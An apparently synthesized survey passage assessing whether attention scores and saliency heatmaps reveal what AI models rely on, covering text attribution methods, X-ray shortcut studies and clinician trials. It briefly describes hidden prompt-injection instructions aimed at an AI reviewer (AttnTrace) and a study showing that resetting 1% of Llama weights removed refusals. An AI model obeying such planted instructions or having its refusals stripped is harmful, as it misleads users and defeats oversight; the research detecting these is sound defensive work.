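A link of 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so one weak link is enough to make a whole route weak. In the three-token example with two layers, the scores are 0.17 for the first token, 0.05 for "the" and 0.38 for "fever". With 12 layers, the first token and "fever" tie at 0.06. So in this example the method greatly reduces the first token's advantage but doesn't remove it.

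Jin and colleagues measured influence by replacing 12 words in each of 576 prompts with random words of the same kind and recording how much the model's preference for its answer changed. Most prompts were artificial lists of records such as "river: M", with a question about one of them. The rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. RIFT's average rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the model and the kind of prompt, while rollout's never exceeded 0.37. The measured effects are noisy, since two different replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the word containing the answer first in 115 of 128 prompts.

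This is the best evidence so far that attention weights alone can show what a decision depended on, but it is narrower than it looks. Much of the correlation in the artificial prompts comes from telling the relevant records apart from everything else. Among the remaining words, it fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. RIFT also predicts the absolute size of effects, so a reader can't tell from a high score whether a word counted for or against the answer. For signed effects, the correlation was 0.29 to 0.47. The texts had at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. Jin and colleagues scored only correct answers to the Wikipedia questions, though an overseer most needs help with wrong ones.

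Jin and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the largest attention weight that the answer position gives a word in any layer, averaged over heads. It trailed RIFT by only 0.03 to 0.20, which puts it at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, well above rollout, the most famous correction to raw attention. One likely reason the simpler score did well is that the best route from the word holding the answer was almost always a single jump, so there was little to trace. The 12 words came from the records, the filler text and the paragraphs, so the test largely avoided attention sinks, which would have been a problem for this score.

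### Learning which heads to trust

Another approach is to keep the heads separate and find out by experiment which ones are informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$ one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. The score of a part of the input, such as a sentence, is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{(\ell h)}$$

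where $a_i^{(\ell h)}$ is the attention that part $i$ receives from the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients of this method, AT2, they block attention to a random half of the input, record how likely the model still is to give its original answer, and repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. Training then adjusts the coefficients until the scores of the parts that remain predict the recorded likelihoods.

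In the earlier pooling example, head A gave the first token 0.70 and "fever" 0.20, while head B gave them 0.10 and 0.80. If training produced coefficients of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, "fever" would score 0.74 and the first token 0.16, compared with 0.50 and 0.40 for the plain average.

On two language models, AT2 did about as well as methods that run many removals for every new case. The plain average did quite badly on one of the two, Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, so they seem to carry over between tasks.

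Yan and colleagues adapted the idea to images, sound and video. The untrained version of their method, OmniTrace, adds up attention over the last third of the layers. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the parts of the input it ranked highest did 77% to 96% as much damage as hiding the parts picked by removing each one in turn. On documents with images in another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the untrained version reached only about a quarter. Training the head coefficients raised that to 96%, and four fifths of their weight fell outside the last third of the layers. The attention weights did contain the evidence, but mostly in layers the untrained version left out, and its output would not have warned a user of this. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, about half of the trained coefficients were negative, so more attention from those heads indicated that a part mattered less.

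Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention to find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a long text, such as a line in a research paper telling an AI reviewer to be positive. This is a good test because the researchers planted the instructions themselves and know where they are. Averaging attention over a whole passage dilutes the few tokens that matter, so the method averages only the highest weights in each passage. Two passages that push towards the same answer also split the attention between them, so the method repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages. On one set of questions, 95% of the passages it flagged were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. An earlier method based on removals scored 80% on both measures. The researchers report that AT2 did worse, possibly because the heads that matter differ between tasks. That fits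 badly with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that the coefficients carry over, and the disagreement matters to anyone who wants to train a score once and use it in a hospital.

The choice of training target matters even more. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to turn 24 attention weights per token in BERT's last layer into an importance score. ExpNet learned to predict which words people, or in some cases another AI model, had marked as justifying the correct label, rather than the effect of removing words. It matched human markings better than 13 other methods, with F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.47 against 0.35 to 0.40 for the best competitor on each task. Mihaila argues that agreement with people is a more principled test than removing words where the stakes are high, because removal creates unnatural text.

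That objection to removals is fair, but the conclusion is backwards for oversight. If a model flags a post because it mentions a minority, ExpNet will tend to highlight a more acceptable word. It also learned only from cases the classifier got right. A score trained this way could make a bad model look reasonable more reliably than raw attention does.

### Passing the output's score backwards

Relevance propagation divides a model's output score among the units that produced it. It needs a special rule for attention, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the two main rules. One holds the attention weights fixed and passes relevance only through the value vectors. The other, AttnLRP, also passes some relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights.

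*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a flaw in how AttnLRP splits credit for a product. For example, in $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, if the program first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule gives half of the 24 to the 4 and divides the other half equally between the 2 and the 3, so the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The scores therefore depend on how the program was written, even though the function is the same and setting any one of the numbers to zero changes the result by 24.

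You and colleagues then compared the methods with the effect of removing each token from BERT's input. On single sentences from film reviews, rollout had a correlation of 0.08 with these effects, AttnLRP 0.22, and the rule with fixed weights 0.52. On full reviews, the two rules were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The ranking depends on the test. When You and colleagues removed tokens from the sentences cumulatively, in order of relevance, AttnLRP scored 0.83, slightly better than the rule with fixed weights (0.79) and a ranking based on the single removals (0.78). Single removals are an imperfect standard because they miss redundant evidence.

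In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier rules assign no relevance to a token's position, although the model uses word order. Their rules do, and scored better in removal tests on text and images. But their final score adds up only positive contributions, so an overseer still could not see that "fever" had counted against a diagnosis. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies relevance propagation to models of gene activity, selects a different set of rules for each architecture by testing which is most faithful. This is sensible, but it means someone has to run the removal experiments before anyone can trust the relevance scores.

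### Half an explanation of speech

Speech recognition is an unusually favourable case, because each written word corresponds to a moment in the recording. The models have an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text, and the decoder's tokens attend to the encoder's output through cross-attention. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared the cross-attention weights with maps made by blanking random parts of the sound 20,000 times and measuring how the output changed.

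Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about half of what matters in the input. They base this on correlations that lay between 0.49 and 0.63 in most settings. Correlations of that size mean only 24% to 40% of shared variation, so "half" is generous. Single heads did worse than averages, with correlations from about −0.02 to 0.52 in the smallest model. Part of the mismatch arises because the encoder mixes neighbouring moments before the decoder attends to them. When the researchers blanked parts of the encoder's output instead of the sound, the correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75.

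They also removed the moments that each map ranked highest and measured how much the transcript degraded, on a scale where 100 is the most damage. Cross-attention scored 41.2. The blanking map scored 52.9 when reduced to the same resolution, and 91.3 in full detail. Most of the gap between attention and the full map therefore comes from information about which sound frequencies mattered at each moment, which attention can't represent. But running the models and saving their attention took 2.5 to 6.5 minutes for the test recordings, while the blanking maps took between 27 hours and 8 days.

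### Cost, access and agreement

| Score | Extra computation | What it needs from the model | Agreement with measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 milliseconds | Attention weights of every layer | 0.29 |
| Attention flow | About 73 seconds | Attention weights of every layer | 0.12 |
| RIFT | 1.3 milliseconds | Attention weights of every layer | 0.62 |
| AT2 | Under half a run of the model, after about 64,000 runs for training | Attention from the answer's tokens | Similar to 32 or more removals per case |
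| OmniTrace, untrained | No extra runs | Attention from the answer's tokens, upper layers | 77–96% of removal's effect on one model, about a quarter on another's documents |
| Relevance propagation | About one backward pass | The model's full internal computation | 0.22–0.52 in BERT |
| Replacing each word | One run per word (4 to 11 seconds in total) | Only its output probabilities | 0.65 between two replacements |

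The first three rows and the last come from Jin and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, and the others come from different models and tests, so the last column can't be used to rank all the rows. On the Wikipedia questions, though, attention flow took several times longer than the experiment it is meant to replace and gave the user almost no information.

The last row also weakens the case for approximations when one decision matters a lot. A hospital that wants to know what a system used in a 200-word note can replace the words one by one in a few seconds. Approximate scores, which take little compute, are more useful for long records, hours of video and platforms that check millions of posts, where they can show which few parts are worth removing in a proper test.

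An overseer could also ask the model for its sources. Yan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Of 120 responses about audio that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. When the model cited a valid source, hiding the audio that OmniTrace had picked did 3.1 times as much damage as hiding the audio the model had cited. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%. The other two models cited sources more often. Neither method is always better, because for video and documents the sources MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited mattered more than those OmniTrace picked.

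### Attention as a signal for another program

Attention weights can help with oversight even when no person could make sense of them. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a simple classifier to flag answers that are likely to be false. For every head, they calculated how much attention each token receives on average from later tokens, sorted these numbers and kept the largest few. The classifier's only input is these numbers, without the words they belong to.

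Binkowski and colleagues' method usually worked better than earlier attention-based detectors across four language models and seven sets of questions. The largest value in an attention head nearly always belonged to a token in the prompt, typically the opening marker, but the next largest often belonged to tokens in the model's own answer. They suggest that a model that concentrates on a few such tokens is no longer using its input and is relying instead on patterns learned in training. They describe this as an association and say that confirming the cause would require experiments on the models.

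Such a warning might be more useful to a moderator or doctor than a heatmap, since someone can measure how often it is right. But it would not identify which claim in the answer is false. The detector's success also doesn't justify showing people the weights it uses. A person looking at one coloured note hasn't seen the thousands of past errors from which a classifier can learn that a certain pattern in a certain head predicts a mistake.

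### What a perfect score would leave out

Even a score that predicted the effect of every change to the input without error would only rank parts of the input, and much of what people mean by "what the system is considering" is not in the input.

Knowledge from training is the clearest case of what a corrected attention score would miss. If a patient's note lists warfarin and ibuprofen, and the system advises against combining them because of the risk of bleeding, a perfect score would rank the two drug names highest. But the note doesn't mention that risk, which the model learned in training. If the model had also learned a false interaction between two harmless drugs, the score would rank their names highest too, so the doctor would see the same kind of result for good and bad advice.

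*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method trained to find which of the changes made to Llama 3.1 8B in its final training made it refuse requests. Resetting 1% of the model's weights (the learned numbers in its matrices, not attention weights) to their earlier values removed the refusals, while the model kept its other abilities. A ranking of the words in a harmful request might correctly show that a refusal depended on the word "explosive", but it could not show that the refusal also depended on this 1% of the weights, or how easily someone could remove the model's refusals.

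Corrected scores also omit intermediate conclusions. A system may infer kidney failure from a blood test and therefore lower a drug's dose. The score links the blood test directly to the dose and leaves out the diagnosis, which is the step a doctor would want to check. The scores may also show no trace of an alternative that the model represented and then dropped. If some words made a blood clot in the lung seem likely, but later evidence completely overruled it, removing those words might not change the final diagnosis. Their influence would then be zero, and the display would leave them uncoloured, even though the system had considered them in the everyday sense.

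Models that write out their reasoning before answering make some of these steps visible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied AT2 to such a model, scoring each sentence of its reasoning by its effect on the final answer. These scores can show that an answer depended on a conclusion the model wrote halfway through, but the method can't score steps the model never wrote down.

### Tracing features inside the model

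Researchers look for a model's unwritten steps by identifying features, which are patterns in its internal vectors that tend to appear with a recognisable topic, such as large quantities. They then trace how some features give rise to others. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses relevance propagation for a similar purpose when studying language models' failures. It passes relevance from a vector in one layer to the vectors in an earlier layer, building a graph of intermediate steps instead of a single list of input words.

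An early example of this work, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), follows features through attention heads but holds the attention scores fixed, so it can show what a head copied from "fever" but not why the head attended to that word. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes up this question and describes a growing body of research on which query and key features together produce a high attention score.

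*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which a model has to supply the opposite of "large". A few heads at position 8 attend to "large" at position 5. The researchers calculated which features at position 5 raised the attention when turned into a key, and which features at position 8 selected for them when turned into a query. The features at position 5 respond to large quantities, and those at position 8 include features for comparison and contrast. The same heads then turn the features for "large" into features for "small". An attention display would show only that position 8 attended to "large", while the trace also shows that the attention served to find something to reverse.

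Another way to do the calculation is to delete one feature from a head's input, recompute the attention weights and measure how far they moved, as *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) does. A researcher could use such a method to test whether a head attends to "fever" because the note negates it, which none of the scores for input words can establish.

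This is much closer to what overseers imagine when they look at a coloured word, but it is still a tool for researchers. Someone has to name each feature after looking at examples that activate it, and the name can be wrong or too narrow. Finding the opposite of a common adjective is also far simpler than making a diagnosis. Simple cases can make even attention itself look more reliable than it is. For example, *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found a head in the language model Vicuna that attends cleanly to the answer when the text contains it word for word, and uses that head to identify sources. Other heads involved in the same task spread their attention over unrelated tokens, and even the first head would have no answer to attend to if the text didn't contain one.

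### When there are no weights to show

Every score built from attention requires the attention weights, which many overseers can't get. Companies that offer their models only as an online service generally return the text of an answer without the weights, and Yan and colleagues list this as a limit of their method. A hospital that buys such a service could show attention only if the provider chose to supply it.

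To trace hidden instructions, Wang and colleagues suggest running the same text and answer through an open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and using its attention in place of the original system's. This may well find the passage containing the instructions, because different language models attend to similar parts of a text. But the score then describes the open model. If the original system relied on a hospital's name in the header and the open model didn't, the display would show no sign of that reliance.

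Access to the model isn't always enough either, because fast attention programs such as FlashAttention don't store the weights. Rollout and RIFT need the full table of weights for every layer. For a 28-layer model and a patient record of 100,000 tokens, these tables together have about 280 billion entries, nearly half of them zero. Scores that use only the attention from the answer's tokens don't need most of these entries. AT2 recomputes the weights it needs from saved vectors in less than half the time the model takes to run once, and Yan and colleagues recomputed theirs with negligible error.

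Some models never compute attention weights between tokens. In ordinary attention, the model must compare every query with every key before it mixes the values, because the softmax is applied to those comparisons. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the model can compute $Q(K^\top V)$ instead of $(QK^\top)V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. Both orders give the same result, but the first never produces a table of weights between tokens. A developer could still calculate that table for display, but its entries need not be positive or add up to 1, so they could not be read as shares. Mamba models have no attention heads. For these models, and for closed services, an overseer can still remove or replace part of the input and see whether the output changes.

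## Whether heatmaps reveal a model that relies on the wrong evidence

A heatmap can be useful for oversight if it exposes models that rely on shortcuts, even if it doesn't rank every word or region correctly. Heatmaps have sometimes done this. In 2020, several research teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way and found that it had mostly learned to recognise where the X-rays came from.

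The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the roughly 112,000 others came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the network on X-rays from Spain, it lost half its performance. They then made saliency maps with a gradient-based method that compares each image with many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

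They checked this by swapping the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, only four swaps raised the negative image's odds more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive image's odds more.

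*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a similar discovery, in which Grad-CAM showed that a COVID-19 model relied heavily on the letter "R" in the corner of an X-ray. In both cases the shortcut was a visible object in one place, and developers were the ones reading the maps. DeGrave and colleagues also had good reason to be suspicious before they made any maps, because they knew how the data had been assembled and had seen the drop in performance.

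They still make a good argument for using heatmaps. Testing a model at a new hospital won't expose a shortcut that also works there, and some differences in how patients were positioned held across both of their datasets.

Whether a heatmap reveals that a model relies on the wrong evidence can depend on the kind of map. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* made two kinds for the same model. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are clinically relevant. A finer gradient map highlighted the same areas, along with tubes, monitor wires and annotations.

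### Maps that survive a scrambled model

A map can expose a bad model only if the map depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps do in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until none were left. If a map hardly changes, it can't have been showing what the network learned.

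Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same picture from a completely random network. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Their maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

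Integrated gradients, which averages gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, fell in between. Randomising just the top layers brought the map's rank correlation with the original to about zero, but the bird in the test photograph remained recognisable after many more layers had been randomised. The method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise. A person judging by eye could easily conclude that the randomised network was relying on the bird.

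Failing this test isn't conclusive, because the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random network.

Passing the test proves even less, since a program that converted the model's parameters into random colours would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on an image transformer designed to be interpretable and found that its maps changed a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which doesn't follow.

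### Planting a shortcut

A better test is to build a model with a known shortcut and check whether its maps reveal the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding the tag to other images changed the prediction to the tagged class more than 85% of the time. For a clean model, the limit was 10%.

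They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The ranges below cover four gradient-based methods:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
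| Shortcut model and clean model, both on an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row is in the heatmaps' favor, since the maps highlight the tag when it is in the image. But the second row shows that they also tend to highlight it when the model ignores it. For dogs, the clean model's plain gradient map resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than the shortcut model's did (0.71). An overseer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject the clean model by mistake.

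The third row is about an overseer who doesn't know of the tag and looks at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their results are less clear than that, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But seeing the difference requires a clean model for comparison, which an overseer rarely has, and the maps can't highlight the tag because these images don't contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, but a person would still have to notice any trace of the shortcut in the maps.

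When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods revealed it reliably, even to someone who knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When people saw no explanation of the model's predictions, the shortcut model's median rating was 4, even among those warned about possible shortcuts. When they saw SmoothGrad maps, its median rating was 3, whether or not they had been warned, while the clean model's was 4.

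The maps shifted opinion in the right direction, but only to the middle of the scale. Only one group rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2. That group had been warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how strongly the model responds to a concept that a researcher names in advance. These ratings are weak evidence about doctors, because judging dog classifiers is very different from reading scans.

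Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model uses a particular shortcut to map images that contain the shortcut, and to make the map for the class that the shortcut predicts. Ordinary attention maps can't be made for a chosen class, because the model computes the same weights whichever diagnosis the viewer asks about. CAML, which computes separate weights for each code, is an exception. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of a transformer for breast MRI, had to average its gradient-based maps over the possible outputs to compare them fairly with attention maps.

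### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Many researchers use a simpler check and see whether the heatmap highlights the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods this way on ten findings. None of the methods used attention weights. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to show how closely experts agree.

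One score was overlap (intersection over union), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. The other was hit rate, how often the map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

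Some of the gap probably comes from Grad-CAM's grid of 14 by 14 cells, each about 140 pixels wide on the full image, which is too coarse to outline a wire. The model detected tubes, wires and other devices very well (0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but the overlap for them was only 0.163.

But a low localisation score can also mean that the model is bad. Suppose a model correctly reports an enlarged heart and the map highlights a corner of the X-ray. The model may be using a marker in that corner, which the map shows accurately, or it may be using the heart and the map may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues call the second case their "nightmare scenario", because an overseer would throw out a good model. They conclude that poor localisation doesn't show whether the model or the map is at fault.

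Good localisation is just as ambiguous, because a faulty map can colour the heart when the model used the marker.

Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps were somewhat better when the model was more confident, and suggest that the maps may be safer to use in those cases. But the correlation was only 0.285, and high confidence does little to rule out shortcuts. If a hospital's marker perfectly predicted the label in training, the model will be very confident on images that contain it.

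### An overlap of 0.08

Researchers often read localisation scores generously. In *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics*, Sebukpor, Odezuligbo and colleagues (2025) trained a network that sorted medical images into 26 classes with 99.85% accuracy. Its Grad-CAM maps had a mean overlap of 0.08 with the lesions that pathologists had outlined. Sebukpor and colleagues call this "partial but clinically relevant", and argue that the maps increase clinical trust and show that the network relies on signs of disease rather than artefacts of the dataset.

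If the coloured region and the lesion are the same size, an overlap of 0.08 means that about 15% of the colour falls on the lesion, leaving about 85% of the lesion uncoloured. The same score could come from a coloured region that covers the whole lesion but is 12.5 times its size, or from one that lies entirely inside the lesion and covers 8% of it.

The overlap of 0.08 that Sebukpor and colleagues report could also come from chance. If the coloured region and the lesion each cover about 15% of the image, placing them at random gives an overlap of roughly 0.08. Colouring the entire image gives no information about where the lesion is, yet it scores 0.5 for a tumour that fills half the image, because the score equals the lesion's share of the image. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the regions or the score of a random map alongside its result, so the 0.08 can't show that the maps located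 the lesions better than chance.

A low overlap doesn't prove that a map is useless. Saporta and colleagues show an X-ray where the overlap was 0.078 and the brightest point was still inside the outline. But the claim about artefacts needs much better evidence, especially with this dataset. The images came from eight public collections, each devoted to one category of cancer, and they include brain MRI, kidney CT and microscope images. So a network can tell many of the 26 classes apart by the type of image alone.

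Other papers report much higher scores or make more modest claims. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean overlap of 0.72 for Grad-CAM. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* had no outlines to compare its heatmaps with, and warns against treating the highlighted areas as the boundaries of disease.

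### Attention maps of X-rays and tissue slides

The tests so far mostly concern gradient-based maps. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested attention maps in models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. To address the ambiguity that Saporta and colleagues describe, they separately measured which parts of the image the answer depended on. They covered one small square at a time with grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell.

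In the medical model MedGemma-4B and two fine-tuned versions of it, the attention maps correlated slightly negatively with these effects, at −0.05 to −0.17. For the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation was −0.12. On a second dataset, the MedGemma models' correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.05 to 0.06. All of these correlations are far too weak for a doctor to use.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured how much of the attention, and how much of the effect of covering squares, fell inside boxes that radiologists had drawn around the finding:

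| Model | Share of attention inside the box | Share of the effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.066 | 0.005 |

MedGemma's attention map makes the model look worse than it is, while Qwen's makes that model look much better than it is. LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, is the most worrying case. It gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so it was relying almost entirely on the wording of the question. Its attention could still be drawn as a heatmap over the X-ray, and a doctor couldn't tell from that heatmap that the model had barely used the image.

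Other parts of the study are less convincing. Sadanandan and Behzadan stress that no method put more than 22% of its colour inside radiologists' outlines in these models, whereas two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same tests with Grad-CAM. But for one of those classifiers, Grad-CAM put only 21% inside, and it passed because this was reliably more than chance. The study also reports no classifier results for covering squares, so it isn't clear how well a good map would score on that test. Covering one square at a time also misses redundant evidence.

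There is less evidence for tissue slides, where attention maps are most common. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that researchers widely use these heatmaps to validate models, yet their validity "has barely been investigated". In *xMIL*, Hense and colleagues (2024) applied relevance propagation to slide models instead of displaying their attention weights. The resulting maps were consistently more faithful than earlier kinds, especially when the models predicted biomarkers, such as a genetic change in the tumour. A pathologist may not know what the relevant tissue looks like in these tasks, so a wrong map would be especially hard to spot.

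*GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that, in existing attention-based slide models, the patches a model attends to are not enough for its prediction, the prediction does not need them, and the weights do not identify a definite set of patches. Yet *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for the field, lists highlighting the patches that drive the decision as a strength of attention. Its repeated advice to check whether maps stay stable across hospitals is sound, but a stable map can still misidentify the patches that drive the decision.

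### The right region and the wrong feature

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the evidence was. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can determine a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, including at hospitals they weren't trained on. If more men than women in the training data had COVID-19, a model could use sex as a shortcut. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, so an accurate map might colour that area, where a doctor would expect to see pneumonia.

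In an extreme case from a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones, because the labels had no relation to the digits. Several kinds of saliency map still showed the digit clearly, and Guided Backpropagation marked most of it as evidence for the answer.

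A heatmap also doesn't show how the model combined evidence from different areas. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of heatmaps for tissue slides. If two areas are coloured, either might have been enough for the diagnosis, the model might have needed both, or one might have mattered only because of the other.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, someone has to change that feature and leave the rest of the image alone. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand for the side markers. They also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The redrawn images differed from the originals in how cloudy the lungs were, which is real evidence of disease, but often in their markers and borders too. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed to match. The redrawn images show what changed as well as where, but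 not which of the changes the classifier responded to. Each redrawing network took about a week to train.

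## What clinicians do when shown heatmaps

A doctor could ignore or misread an accurate heatmap, or benefit from an inaccurate one that points at the right spot, so it takes experiments with clinicians to find out whether heatmaps help. Many such experiments now exist, but most measure the value of the AI system's prediction rather than that of the heatmap shown with it.

Researchers measure the effect of a model's prediction by comparing clinicians who see it with clinicians who work alone. To measure the effect of adding a heatmap, they have to compare clinicians who see both with clinicians who see only the prediction. If they instead compare clinicians who see both with unaided clinicians, they will attribute the prediction's effect to the heatmap.

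Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 86 compared clinicians alone with clinicians plus AI. Nearly nine in ten of those comparisons favoured clinicians with AI, which supports the use of AI predictions but isn't evidence about heatmaps. Explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently in 53 of the 140 studies. Strong and colleagues count 38 that reported better interpretability and accuracy, and 22 that reported trouble with the format, such as extra mental effort or overreliance. These counts total 60, so at least seven studies reported both. But the review pools heatmaps with example cases and confidence scores, so the 38 studies don't show that heatmaps helped.

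### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, measured the effects of an AI system's prediction and its heatmap separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, each looked at up to 25 MRI scans of brain tumours and judged whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade tumour. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI system's prediction, and a third time after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it best matched the model's decision process.

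Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the prediction, a statistically significant gain. Adding the map raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain of about one scan in 125 was not statistically significant.

Surgeons in this study changed only 13 of 759 decisions after seeing the map. Four of those changes (31%) were for the worse, and people often cite that percentage, as Ud Din and colleagues do in their 2026 review of explanations in medical imaging. After seeing the prediction alone, surgeons changed 44 decisions, 8 of them (18%) for the worse. With only 13 changes, the true rate for the map could be anywhere from about 9% to 61%, so the study doesn't show that maps mislead surgeons more than predictions do.

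The averages also hide what happened when the AI was wrong. The flow of decisions that the researchers report can be sorted by whether the AI had the right answer:

| Correct decisions by surgeons | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

Seeing the model's prediction raised the number of correct answers by 36 in the top row, where the model was right, and lowered it by 8 in the bottom row, where the model was wrong. An overseer has to catch the errors in the bottom row, and a heatmap should help with this if it exposes bad reasoning. After seeing the heatmap, surgeons abandoned a wrong prediction they had agreed with in three cases and accepted one they had resisted in two others, for a net gain of one more error caught out of 89.

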